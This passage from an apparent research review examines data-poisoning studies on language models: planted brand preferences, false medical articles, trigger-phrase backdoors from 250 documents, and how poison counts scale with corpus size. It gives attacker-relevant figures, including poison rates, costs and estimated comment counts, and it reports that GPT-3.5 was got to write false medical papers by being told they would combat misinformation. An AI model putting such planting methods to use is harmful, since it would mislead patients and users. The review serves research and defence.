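Chat transcripts planted on the web are conspicuous, and a developer could filter out pages with user and assistant labels. Graf and colleagues therefore tried two less obvious formats at the highest poison rate, one labeled only with Q and A, like an FAQ page, and one with no labels. This table gives the change in percentage points for all three formats.

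| Parameters | Base: user and assistant | Base: Q and A | Base: no labels | After SFT: user and assistant | After SFT: Q and A | After SFT: no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +18.2 | +17.7 | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +19.2 | +19.4 | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +19.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +17.9 | +17.4 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
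| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +19.3 | +18.2 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

Labels made little difference to the base models. After SFT, the unlabelled text had no remaining effect on the two largest models, but it had a larger effect on the two smallest than either of the other formats did. The results for the largest models are only weak evidence that planted text has to resemble a chat to last, because the formats differed there by just two or three points and the smallest models don't fit that explanation.

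Part of the drop after SFT may also come from a change in the test format. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of the text planted in it, so a model that had read Q and A text got questions labelled Q. After SFT, they used the model's own chat format, which the planted text had never used. Testing the base models in an unfamiliar format would help to separate the effect of the format change from that of SFT.

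The unlabelled text was still a question followed by an answer. One example asks "Which brand, Citroen or Renault, offers better comfort in their vehicles?" and answers in a short paragraph. Zhang and colleagues also planted only questions and answers. Much of what a real campaign publishes takes other forms, such as news articles, reviews or a page about European rivers that gives the wrong length for the Danube. Neither experiment shows whether a claim in that kind of text would survive post-training.

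### Why the two results differ

The two experiments differ in many ways at once.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 604 million to 7 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Training text | 100 billion tokens | 2.6 to 52 billion tokens |
| Comparisons planted in each model | 100 | 1 |
| Planted share per comparison | About 0.001% on average | 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% |
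| Post-training | SFT, then DPO | SFT |
| Test questions behind each score | 500 | 60 |

A smaller amount of planted text can't explain why less of the effect survived in the experiment by Graf and colleagues. At their highest rate, a single comparison made up about a hundred times as large a share of the training text as the average comparison did in the other experiment.

Model size is also an unlikely explanation. In the smaller models, SFT did remove more of the planted effect as size increased, and if that trend had continued, little should have survived at 7 billion parameters. But Zhang and colleagues found a consistent bias at that size, and their smallest models were about as large as the ones in which Graf and colleagues found almost nothing.

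Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the favoured sentence was more probable. Graf and colleagues describe their score in one place as how often the model prefers the favoured brand and in another as a preference probability. It is probably an average of probabilities, because a count over 60 test questions could only produce multiples of 1.67 percent, and scores such as 73.9 percent fall between those multiples.

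The two kinds of score can give very different numbers for the same change. Suppose that on every test question, a clean model gives the Renault sentence a probability of 51 percent and the Citroen sentence 49 percent, and a poisoned model reverses those figures. Citroen's share of wins would rise from 0 to 100 percent, while its average probability would rise by two points. Real models wouldn't be this uniform, but a remainder of two or three points could look considerably larger when measured by wins. Both groups could check this by scoring their existing models both ways.

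The choice of pairs may also matter, because one unusual pair affects an average over Citroen, Boeing and Pfizer much more than an average over fifty pairs. The 100 comparisons in the earlier experiment may also have reinforced each other by teaching the model a general habit of giving a short verdict in favour of one side. Post-training might weaken such a habit less than it weakens a single isolated preference.

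Both experiments included chat formatting, so that alone doesn't explain the difference. But Zhang and colleagues used five chat formats, and that variety may have taught their models to give the planted answer whatever the format of the question. In a different kind of attack, however, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a triggered behaviour survived post-training better in larger models, and usually better when the planted text was ordinary prose instead of chat transcripts. They also trained their models from scratch, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their findings may not apply to beliefs, because a trigger has no competing text, but they are a reason not to assume that larger models will lose whatever someone plants in them.

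That leaves post-training, where the two groups used different SFT data. Neither varied the data or the length of training to see what removes a planted preference. Graf and colleagues also stopped before DPO, which other work suggests strongly influences brand preferences. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, tracked brand preferences through the post-training of three open models without planting any. Models usually say Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but tend to say Brooks when asked to recommend one. Parikh measured the probability that a model would choose the usual recommendation over the best-known brand in 26 product categories. SFT changed that probability by at most about 6 percentage points in any of the three models, while DPO raised it by 11 to 24.

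The DPO data hardly mentioned these brands. Among 260,000 pairs of answers used for one of the models, Parikh found three in which the better answer named the recommended brand. Post-training can change a preference substantially with almost no text about it, so it is plausible that ordinary SFT data erased a preference for Citroen. It is harder to explain why SFT had a large effect in one study and little in the other. Parikh's models were larger, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and their preferences came from many different texts across the web. A preference learned from 40 texts repeated many times may be easier to remove.

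Zhang and colleagues' clean models also went through DPO, so a shift that affects both sets of models equally cancels out and doesn't undermine their positive result. Such a shift still matters to someone trying to promote a brand of printer, because if DPO moves every model 15 points towards a competitor, a planted gain of five points leaves the promoted brand worse off than before.

Researchers could test the role of SFT without pretraining new models. Zhang and colleagues planned to release models that include poisoned ones saved before post-training. Applying Graf and colleagues' SFT to these and scoring them as before would show whether the different SFT data accounts for the loss.

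## Planted medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of a training corpus with false medical articles and trained models on the result. Clinical reviewers judged what the models wrote, whereas the experiments on car brands and mountains compared the probabilities of two prepared sentences. The poisoned models produced harmful text more often, even when the false articles supplied only 0.001 percent of the training tokens.

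### Choosing the targets

The corpus was The Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets. Alber and colleagues sorted the datasets by whether an outsider could add false text to them if they were collected again today. They classed seven as vulnerable: Common Crawl, the web collection OpenWebText, the code-sharing site GitHub, the discussion sites Hacker News and Stack Exchange, and two sets of user-uploaded subtitles. The other 15 were classed as stable, either because someone vets new material or because nobody can add any. These include court opinions, patents and two datasets from PubMed, the US government's index of medical research. They also classed Wikipedia as stable, but conceded that a well-timed edit could still get into a snapshot.

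The team chose its targets from a list of 60 medical concepts, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. In each field, it planted false articles about ten concepts and left the other ten alone for comparison. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PubMed supplies most of The Pile's mentions of these concepts, but 27.4 percent come from unmoderated web sources.

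GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote the articles after the researchers told it that the text would help to combat misinformation. They asked for articles that read like real research papers with promising conclusions. An article could suggest that a procedure doesn't work for its usual purpose, recommend it for the wrong purpose, or play down its risks. The model produced 5,000 articles per concept, averaging 600 tokens each, and 50,000 articles cost less than $100. One article described the safety of performing a craniotomy, an operation that opens the skull, without anaesthesia.

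These instructions produced many different false claims about each concept, whereas a real campaign would normally repeat one.

### Models and poison rates

The researchers ran two sets of experiments. They put the false articles directly into the training batches, so the text never had to pass a crawler or a filter.

| | Three medical fields | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.3 billion | 4 billion |
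| Training text | 31.4 billion tokens | 104.7 billion tokens |
| Poison rates | 0.5% and 1% | 0.1% down to 0.001% |
| Planted tokens | 157 million and 314 million | 105 million down to 1 million |

All of these rates are shares of the whole training text. The news site TechSpot describes the 0.5 and 1 percent as shares of the text on the relevant topics, which would make the attack look much smaller than it was. At 1 percent, each batch of about a million tokens contained about 10,500 from false articles, and each of the 50,000 false articles would have appeared about ten times during training. At 0.001 percent, 2,000 articles were enough to make up the share, so each appeared roughly once. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, repeated each planted exchange hundreds of times.

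### How much more harm the poisoned models did

These were base models, so the researchers gave them the beginning of a text to continue, such as the name of a concept followed by "treatment" or "risks". For vaccines, the openings included "side effects of", "dangers" and "may cause". Reviewers read hundreds of passages from clean and poisoned models and judged whether each could harm a patient. Tian and Rizoiu note that the reviewers didn't know which model had written each passage.

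Generating enough vaccine articles to make up 0.001 percent of the training data cost $5. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the researchers as finding a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content. This must mean 4.8 percentage points, or about one extra harmful passage in every 21. Detecting a relative increase of 4.8 percent, say from 10 to 10.5 percent of passages, would take tens of thousands of passages.

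TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information at the same poison rate. This more alarming figure includes errors that a clean model would make anyway.

The evidence for an effect at this lowest rate is fairly weak. The physician Babatunde Carew, who summarised the study for other doctors, gives the P value as 0.038, so chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 4 percent of such comparisons. That is just inside the usual cut-off of 5 percent, and the team tested several rates. The researchers also seem to have trained only one model per condition. Two clean models trained with different random seeds might differ by a percentage point or two in how often they write something harmful, and reading more passages from the same two models wouldn't reveal that. Harm also increased at the higher rates, which makes the result more believable, but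 the study doesn't establish 0.001 percent as a precise threshold.

TechSpot also reports that the models poisoned at 0.5 and 1 percent wrote more harmful text about medical subjects that the articles hadn't targeted. A false article about one drug also mentions diseases and other treatments, which could explain some of this. The models may also have learned more generally to write like a bad research paper. Either way, somebody trying to plant one claim unnoticed wouldn't want this side effect.

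### Why the benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, all of which use questions with fixed answer choices. The best known, MedQA, uses questions from medical licensing exams, while in PubMedQA the model answers yes, no or maybe based on a research abstract. The researchers averaged each model's answers over every possible order of the choices, since models tend to favour some positions over others.

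These benchmarks cover all of medicine, while the planted articles covered only a handful of topics. If 13 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions were about vaccines and poisoning made a model get 5 percent of those wrong, the expected loss would be less than one question. Models this small also tend to score only a little above guessing on licensing exams, so they have few correct answers to lose. A larger model that knew more medicine might show more damage.

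The test format also hides errors. PubMedQA supplies the abstract that contains the answer, so it mostly tests reading comprehension. A model that chooses the right option can still write something false when it has no options to choose from, as Tian and Rizoiu found with capital cities.

A fall in a benchmark score would also be hard to interpret. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capitals, its score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, fell by 4.4 points. But the score of a model trained on true statements fell almost as much, with a difference of only 0.3 points. With false statements about the spleen, the score fell by 8.0 points, and the difference between the two models was 0.2 points. Nearly all of the loss came from the additional training rather than the false content.

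Someone can also plant medical misinformation by altering a finished model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, by Han, Nebelung and colleagues, reports that changing 1.1 percent of a model's weights inserted false medical facts while performance on other biomedical tasks held up. This attack requires access to the model, which someone posting web pages doesn't have.

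A better test would have the model write freely about the poisoned subject and compare the result with a clean model's. But a hospital doesn't know which subject to test and rarely has a clean version of the model. It could at least ask reviewers for more than one score. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers separately scored whether an answer was correct, whether it repeated the misinformation, how well it fitted the clinical facts and how much harm it could do. The misinformation in that study was in the prompt, but the same scoring would work for poisoned models and would distinguish a model that repeats the planted claim from one that has become worse at medicine in general.

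### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built a filter for what a model writes. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets, each made up of two concepts and the relationship between them, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". Their graph, BIOS, had 416,302 triplets connecting 21,706 concepts, which software had extracted from PubMed. The filter works as follows:

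1. GPT-4 reads a passage and turns its medical claims into triplets.
2. A smaller model, MedCPT, converts the parts of each triplet into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. This lets the program match "lung cancer" in the passage to "lung carcinoma" in the graph. If the graph has the exact term, the program uses that.
3. The program looks up the matched triplet. It accepts the claim if the triplet is in the graph and flags it if not.
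4. If the claim contains a negation, the program reverses the verdict. For "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", it looks for a triplet in which aspirin may treat that kind of stroke, finds none, and accepts the claim.

The filter caught 91.9 percent of harmful passages (recall), and 80.3 percent of the passages it flagged were harmful (precision). Together, these give the F1 score of 85.7 percent in the abstract.

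The study's supplement also gives the filter's overall accuracy, 78.1 percent, which makes it possible to work out how often the filter flagged harmless text. If h is the share of test passages that were harmful, the filter missed 0.081h and raised false alarms on 0.919h × (1/0.803 − 1), or 0.2255h. Together these make up the 21.9 percent of verdicts that were wrong:

0.081h + 0.2255h = 0.219, so h ≈ 0.715

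About 71 percent of the test passages were therefore harmful, and the filter flagged 56 percent of the harmless ones. The table shows what the same error rates would produce on 1,000 passages if only 5 percent were harmful.

| | As tested (71% harmful) | If 5% were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 657 | 46 |
| Harmful, missed | 58 | 4 |
| Harmless, flagged | 161 | 536 |
| Harmless, accepted | 124 | 414 |
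| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 8% |

In ordinary use, then, more than nine in ten warnings could be false alarms. The F1 score does not reflect this because so much of the test material was harmful that a filter flagging every passage would have scored 83 percent.

The triplet lookup was 99.4 percent accurate when the researchers tested it on triplets taken from the graph, with shuffled versions as the false claims. Most of the errors must therefore come from extracting the claims, matching them, or true statements that the graph doesn't contain. With a second graph, UMLS, the lookup recognised only about 11 percent of true relationships, and UMLS had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy. True claims about a new treatment would likewise be missing from any graph that nobody had updated.

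In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues consider simple lookups inadequate for this reason. Their method, FAITH, looks for paths that connect two concepts through other concepts and gives each claim a score instead of accepting or rejecting it. Neither method would help much with slanted sentiment.

### Attempts to repair the models

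The team tried three ordinary remedies on the 4-billion-parameter models, and none significantly reduced harmful text. For the model poisoned at 0.001 percent, they put an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine before each prompt and, in a separate test, added the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts to the prompt. They also fine-tuned the model poisoned at 0.1 percent on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

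This is weaker evidence of persistence than it sounds. At 0.001 percent, the full effect of poisoning was barely statistically significant, so a remedy that halved it would probably have appeared to fail in a test with a similar number of passages. The first two remedies also suit models that can follow instructions and use supplied documents, and Alber and colleagues acknowledge that these models had never learned to do either. The fine-tuning result is more informative, but a set of medical questions is far narrower than the post-training with which Graf and colleagues removed most of a planted brand preference.

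### From more harm to a chosen claim

The study is good evidence that false medical text in a corpus makes small base models write more harmful text. It is much weaker evidence that an attacker could get a commercial chatbot to tell patients one particular thing. The reviewers counted harmful passages of every kind, so a model could score badly without repeating a specific claim from the articles. The study did not test planting one consistent claim, which might work better, since Krestnikov's small models were less affected by random errors than by consistent ones.

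The effect should also depend on what the corpus already contains. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched for twelve disputed medical claims in public corpora that nobody had poisoned for the study. They estimated that 46,000 documents in Dolma supported a link between vaccines and autism, which was 31 percent of the documents that took a side. That version of Dolma had 2.3 trillion tokens, so 100 billion tokens of training data drawn from it would contain about 2,000 such documents without any attack, the same number of vaccine articles that Alber and colleagues planted.

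Only about 330 documents in Dolma supported magnet therapy for arthritis, but they made up 66 percent of those that took a side. None of the three models with known training corpora denied that magnet therapy works or that fluoridated water increases cancer risk, another claim that most of the relevant documents supported. Jia and colleagues found that, in the two models they checked, the share of supporting documents predicted the answers better than the number did. Twelve claims are too few to establish a rule, but someone planting misinformation would presumably find it easier to dominate an obscure subject than to outweigh everything written about vaccines.

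The wording of the question also mattered. When Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models whether there was any evidence for a claim, 10 percent of the answers supported it. When they took the claim for granted and asked how the supposed effect worked, 31 percent did. Some of the openings that Alber and colleagues used for vaccines, such as "dangers", also suggest that the claim is true, so their harm rates may not apply to neutral questions.

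Alber and colleagues estimated that their attack on a larger model, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They kept the poison rate at 0.001 percent, which assumes that the amount of planted text has to grow in proportion to the corpus.

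## Whether the amount needed grows with the corpus

If the effect depends on the number of planted articles rather than their share of the corpus, Alber and colleagues' larger attack might need only 2,000 articles, not 40,000. Some corpora now exceed 30 trillion tokens, so the two assumptions give very different estimates of how hard it is to poison a commercial model. If the number matters, a growing corpus also helps the attacker, who has more pages on which to plant the same text.

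### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

Most earlier experiments fixed the poisoned share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found made the best use of a limited computing budget. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, while the number of poisoned documents stayed at 100, 250 or 500.

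Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create the same gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had built. They measured its effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The result was nearly the same across model sizes, even though the planted share differed by a factor of more than 20.

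In the main runs, model size and corpus size rose together, so larger models could have offset the dilution by learning better from few examples. To check this, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. This fourfold difference in clean text also had little effect on the attack. That is better evidence for a fixed number, although it covers a much narrower range than the comparison between model sizes.

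Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and fine-tuning experiments gave a similar result. When the researchers then continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but they couldn't determine why.

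None of the models in this work learned a false claim, though people often cite it as evidence that 250 web pages can change a model's answers about a subject. Souly and colleagues describe their backdoors as a narrow subset of possible attacks and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They also didn't test whether the backdoors from pretraining survive post-training.

### Competition from true statements

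A larger corpus normally contains more of the true statements that a false claim has to compete with. Suppose that true statements of some fact appear at a rate of t per token in a corpus of D tokens, and somebody plants n false ones. A model that simply matched these frequencies would give the false version a probability of

p = n / (n + tD)

For a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, t is zero and p is 1, however large the corpus. For a false claim, p reaches one half only when n equals tD, so doubling the corpus doubles the number of false statements needed. The formula leaves out a lot, including whether n statements are enough for the model to learn anything, but it shows how a fixed number could be enough for a backdoor and not for a false claim.

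Some evidence suggests that the amount of true text does grow with the corpus. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in each of five training datasets named both the subject and the answer of thousands of trivia questions. The datasets came from different sources, but the rank correlations between their counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Facts that appeared often in one dataset nearly always appeared often in the others, so adding more web text is unlikely to leave a well-known fact without true text to counter false claims about it.

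The balance between true and false text also appears to matter. In Krestnikov's experiments, models preferred the consistent false rule in 72 percent of comparisons when it supplied 60 percent of the maths solutions instead of half, and in 90 percent when it supplied 80 percent of them. Similarly, Jia and colleagues found that the share of documents supporting a medical claim predicted a model's answers better than the number of such documents did.

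A direct test would plant a fixed number of false statements about a well-known fact and vary the amount of true text around them. None of the experiments described so far does this.

### Planted preferences, counted in tokens

The brand experiment by Graf and colleagues comes closer, because it planted a preference with no trigger in models of five sizes. They reported the results by poison rate, but the same rate meant more planted tokens in the larger models. With about 40 training tokens per parameter, the amount is

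planted tokens = 40 × parameters × poison rate

The table below ranks ten of the fifteen poisoned base models by the number of planted tokens, calculated with this formula. The token counts are approximate, and Graf and colleagues don't make this comparison.

| Planted tokens | Parameters | All training tokens | Poison rate | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.001% | +3.0 |
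| 60,000 | 150 million | 6 billion | 0.001% | +4.7 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 10.4 billion | 0.001% | +6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 28.4 billion | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 6 billion | 0.01% | +16.0 |
| 1.04 million | 260 million | 10.4 billion | 0.01% | +15.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.1% | +18.6 |
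| 2.8 million | 709 million | 28.4 billion | 0.01% | +17.6 |

The shift closely follows the number of planted tokens. About 260,000 tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and 284,000 moved a model eleven times its size, trained on eleven times as much clean text, by 11.1 points. At 2.6 and 2.8 million tokens, the same two models moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points. If the shift depended only on the planted share of the training text, the larger model should have moved much less in both comparisons.

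One pair of results doesn't fit so well. The largest model moved by 11.2 points with 520,000 planted tokens, while the model with 150 million parameters moved by 16.0 points with 600,000. The larger corpus may have diluted the planted text, or the difference may be noise, since each figure is an average over only three brand pairs.

The agreement at 2.6 and 2.8 million tokens is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shifts level off at around 20 points. The five models left out of the table had between 5.2 and 52 million planted tokens, and all shifted by 18.7 to 20.7 points. Near that ceiling, dilution could offset much of the planted text without noticeably reducing the shift.

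The planted text was also unusually repetitive. Each pair of brands had 40 short texts of roughly 50 tokens, so every text appeared about 130 times in the 260,000 planted tokens. A real campaign with more varied text might need a different amount.

The pattern also disappears after SFT, which removed more of the shift in larger models. The two models with about 260,000 and 284,000 planted tokens kept shifts of 5.5 and 1.5 points, so the number of planted tokens does not predict the size of the shift in the assistants.

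Even for base models, the result may apply only to preferences that little other text in the corpus contradicts. The unpoisoned models were nearly neutral between the brands, which suggests that the web text was fairly balanced. More such text would only weakly counteract a planted preference for one brand, whereas more text about rivers would keep contradicting a false claim about Europe's longest river by naming the Volga.

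### Larger corpora and larger models

Both experiments mostly compare larger models trained on larger corpora with smaller models trained on smaller ones. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied model size and corpus size separately. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens and inserted the same texts in each corpus, including book passages, biographies and test questions, with individual texts appearing up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the texts less well on nearly all tasks than the one trained on 100 billion. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a text than the smaller ones did.

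Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Their results show that extra clean text weakens memorization, even when it doesn't contradict the inserted text. But they tested only two corpus sizes, which isn't enough to show that five times as much text requires five times as many copies.

The results may differ from those of the backdoor experiments because the models had to learn different things. All 250 poisoned documents taught one simple rule, while Wei and colleagues tested whether models remembered the details of many different texts. Models easily forget details when the copies are far apart. In another set of runs, the researchers inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, and the final model didn't remember them.

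*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) may reconcile the two findings. The researchers mixed biographies of invented people into web text and found that a model learned almost none of them until their share of the mix passed a threshold. Below that threshold, more training barely helped, and a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

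Gu and colleagues explain this by the limited amount of information a model can store. Training favours whatever reduces the overall loss most, and a rare fact reduces it so little that the space is better used for something else. A larger model has room for rarer facts. In their experiments, the minimum frequency f at which a model with M parameters learned a fact fell as

f ∝ 1 / M^1.15

The number of appearances required in a corpus of D tokens is f × D. If developers increase the text in proportion to the size of the model, D is proportional to M, and

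number required ∝ M / M^1.15 = M^−0.15

A model 20 times as large, trained on 20 times as much text, would therefore need about 0.63 times as many appearances of the fact. An experimenter who scaled both together would see the required number of appearances stay nearly constant, even though the fact had to make up a minimum share of the text at every model size.

This is an extrapolation from invented biographies, and it doesn't explain why halving or doubling the text made so little difference to the gibberish backdoor. It also depends on how developers train their models. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the main backdoor experiments. If the minimum share for a model of that size stays the same, a planted fact would need more than 90 times as many mentions as it would at 20 tokens per parameter.

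The same theory suggests that someone with limited text would do better to repeat one claim many times than to plant many claims a few times each. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of a set of real biographies and repeated the rest more often, keeping the total share of the training data the same, the model learned four times as many facts. Adding very short summaries, amounting to a tenth of the original tokens, had a similar effect. So a short comment that repeats one claim may teach a model more per token than a long article that mentions it once.

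Measures of general damage don't settle the dispute. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that poisoned models became worse at predicting clean text as the poison rate rose, following a power law. But they compared models trained on equal amounts of text, so doubling the rate also doubled the number of poisoned tokens. In any case, someone planting a claim would prefer to leave the rest of the model undamaged.

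### How often a fact has to appear

Even a planted claim that nothing contradicts has to appear often enough for a model to learn it. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, estimated how often by inserting biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of web text, with 1 to 256 biographies of each person. Their model, with about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. It learned most of the others after 10 to 100 appearances.

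In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted facts about invented companies and other entities, paraphrasing them in different documents. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times a fact appeared, so each doubling added a similar amount. Someone planting false claims would get most of the benefit from the first few hundred copies and much less from each later copy.

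Real facts show a similar pattern over a wider range. Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on trivia questions. Its accuracy was 25 percent when about 10 documents named both the subject and the answer, and more than 55 percent when 10,000 did. Rare facts might be harder, so the researchers also removed the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents themselves had raised accuracy.

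Larger models also recall rarer facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. Across 16 of them, parameter count and the topic's coverage in the training data together explained 60 percent of the variation in recall. A large commercial model could therefore need far fewer appearances than the 10 to 100 that Lu and Zhang found, although such models also train on far more text.

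Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, changed the documents that a model was trained on shortly before it learned particular facts. They used early versions of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, predecessors of Olmo 3. For a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris", they took a short stretch of training, replaced every document in it that mentioned both France and Paris, and reran that stretch.

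Accuracy on the affected facts fell, but it remained 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always choosing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, 17 to 44 percent of the total. When they instead moved documents that mentioned both names to an earlier stretch of training, the model learned many of the facts, but not all, earlier than it otherwise would have.

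The first result suggests that counting only direct statements of a fact underestimates how much text competes with a planted claim. Articles about shipping on the Volga or towns along the Danube may help a model learn which river is longer, even if they never compare the two. Documents from earlier in training, which the researchers left in place, probably also account for some of the remaining accuracy. The second result favors somebody planting a claim, since it shows that adding relevant documents can teach a model a fact.

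### An obscure river and a famous one

The answer can depend on the subject. Suppose one person wants to plant a false length for a minor tributary of the Danube, and another wants models to say that the Danube is Europe's longest river. Suppose the corpus contains 10 documents that mention both the tributary and its true length, and 100,000 that mention both the Volga and its status as the longest river. Trivia questions often concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 such documents, according to Kandpal and colleagues, so the tributary is more obscure than most quiz subjects and the Volga is at the well-known end of that range.

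Many of these documents don't state the fact in question. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 documents by hand, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question. At that rate, there are about 3 true statements about the tributary and 33,000 about the Volga. The calculation also assumes that a model needs 50 appearances to learn a fact, which is within the range that Lu and Zhang found, and that a planter wants at least as many false statements as true ones. The last two rows of the table use the survival rates that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, and assume that no website removes any of the comments.

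| | Tributary | Longest river |
|---|---|---|
| True statements in the original corpus | 3 | 33,000 |
| False statements needed | 50 | 33,000 |
| True statements in a corpus 20 times as large | 67 | 670,000 |
| False statements needed | 67 | 670,000 |
| Comments to post, original corpus | 1,300 | 840,000 |
| Comments to post, larger corpus | 1,700 | 17 million |

When the corpus grows twentyfold, the number of false statements needed for the tributary rises by only a third. Nearly all of them are needed just to make the model learn the claim, so the number looks fixed. For the longest river, the false statements have to match the true ones, so the number needed grows in step with the corpus.

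The figures are only illustrative. The 50 appearances come from a small model and a small corpus. If the minimum rises with the amount of training text, as the results of Gu and colleagues imply for a model of fixed size, a planter would need more than 67 false statements about the tributary in the larger corpus. In a model that copies frequencies, planting as many false statements as there are true ones produces only a tie. A planter who wants the false answer nearly every time would need more, and one satisfied with an occasional error would need fewer.

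Language matters as well, because models share little knowledge between languages. Gaber and colleagues trained a model with 360 million parameters on English and Arabic, and found that reading a fact in one language improved recall in the other by only 0.9 percent as much as reading it in that other language. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9 percent. Graf and colleagues expect that planted text can more easily become a large share of a language's web text when that language has less text online. Fewer true statements would contradict a claim about the Danube planted only in such a language, but the claim would probably have little effect on a model's answers in English.

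## False facts taught to models already trained

Training a finished model a little further lets researchers test larger models, and many more claims, than they could by pretraining from scratch. However, the false text in these experiments is concentrated, and it usually comes last, so no later training weakens its effect.

### True and false versions of 52 facts

*Layer of Truth* simulates continual pretraining, in which a developer keeps a model up to date by resuming next-token training on newly collected text. The researchers chose 52 simple facts and paired each with a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France or 8 for the square root of 49. They expressed both versions in the style of news items, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of text. Then they trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these texts alone.

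The poisoning ratio in this experiment is the share of those texts that give the wrong answer. At 50 percent, the training text named Marseille as often as Paris. A web corpus could have the same ratio for one fact and still have an overall poison rate close to zero.

| Texts giving the wrong answer | Model answers giving the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

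The paper's abstract reports more than 55 percent for ratios of 50 to 100 percent, but in the detailed results only the two highest ratios exceed 55 percent.

Typically, 25 to 35 percent of answers matched neither version. If 30 percent did at every ratio, the wrong version made up 7 to 13 percent of the remaining answers at a ratio of 10 percent, and 39 to 47 percent at a ratio of 50 percent. The models therefore nearly copied the proportions in the new text, and whatever they had learned about Paris in pretraining did little to protect them.

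When all the text was false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 training steps. The paper puts this at 100,000 tokens, but its batch settings allow for about a million, or about 20,000 per fact.

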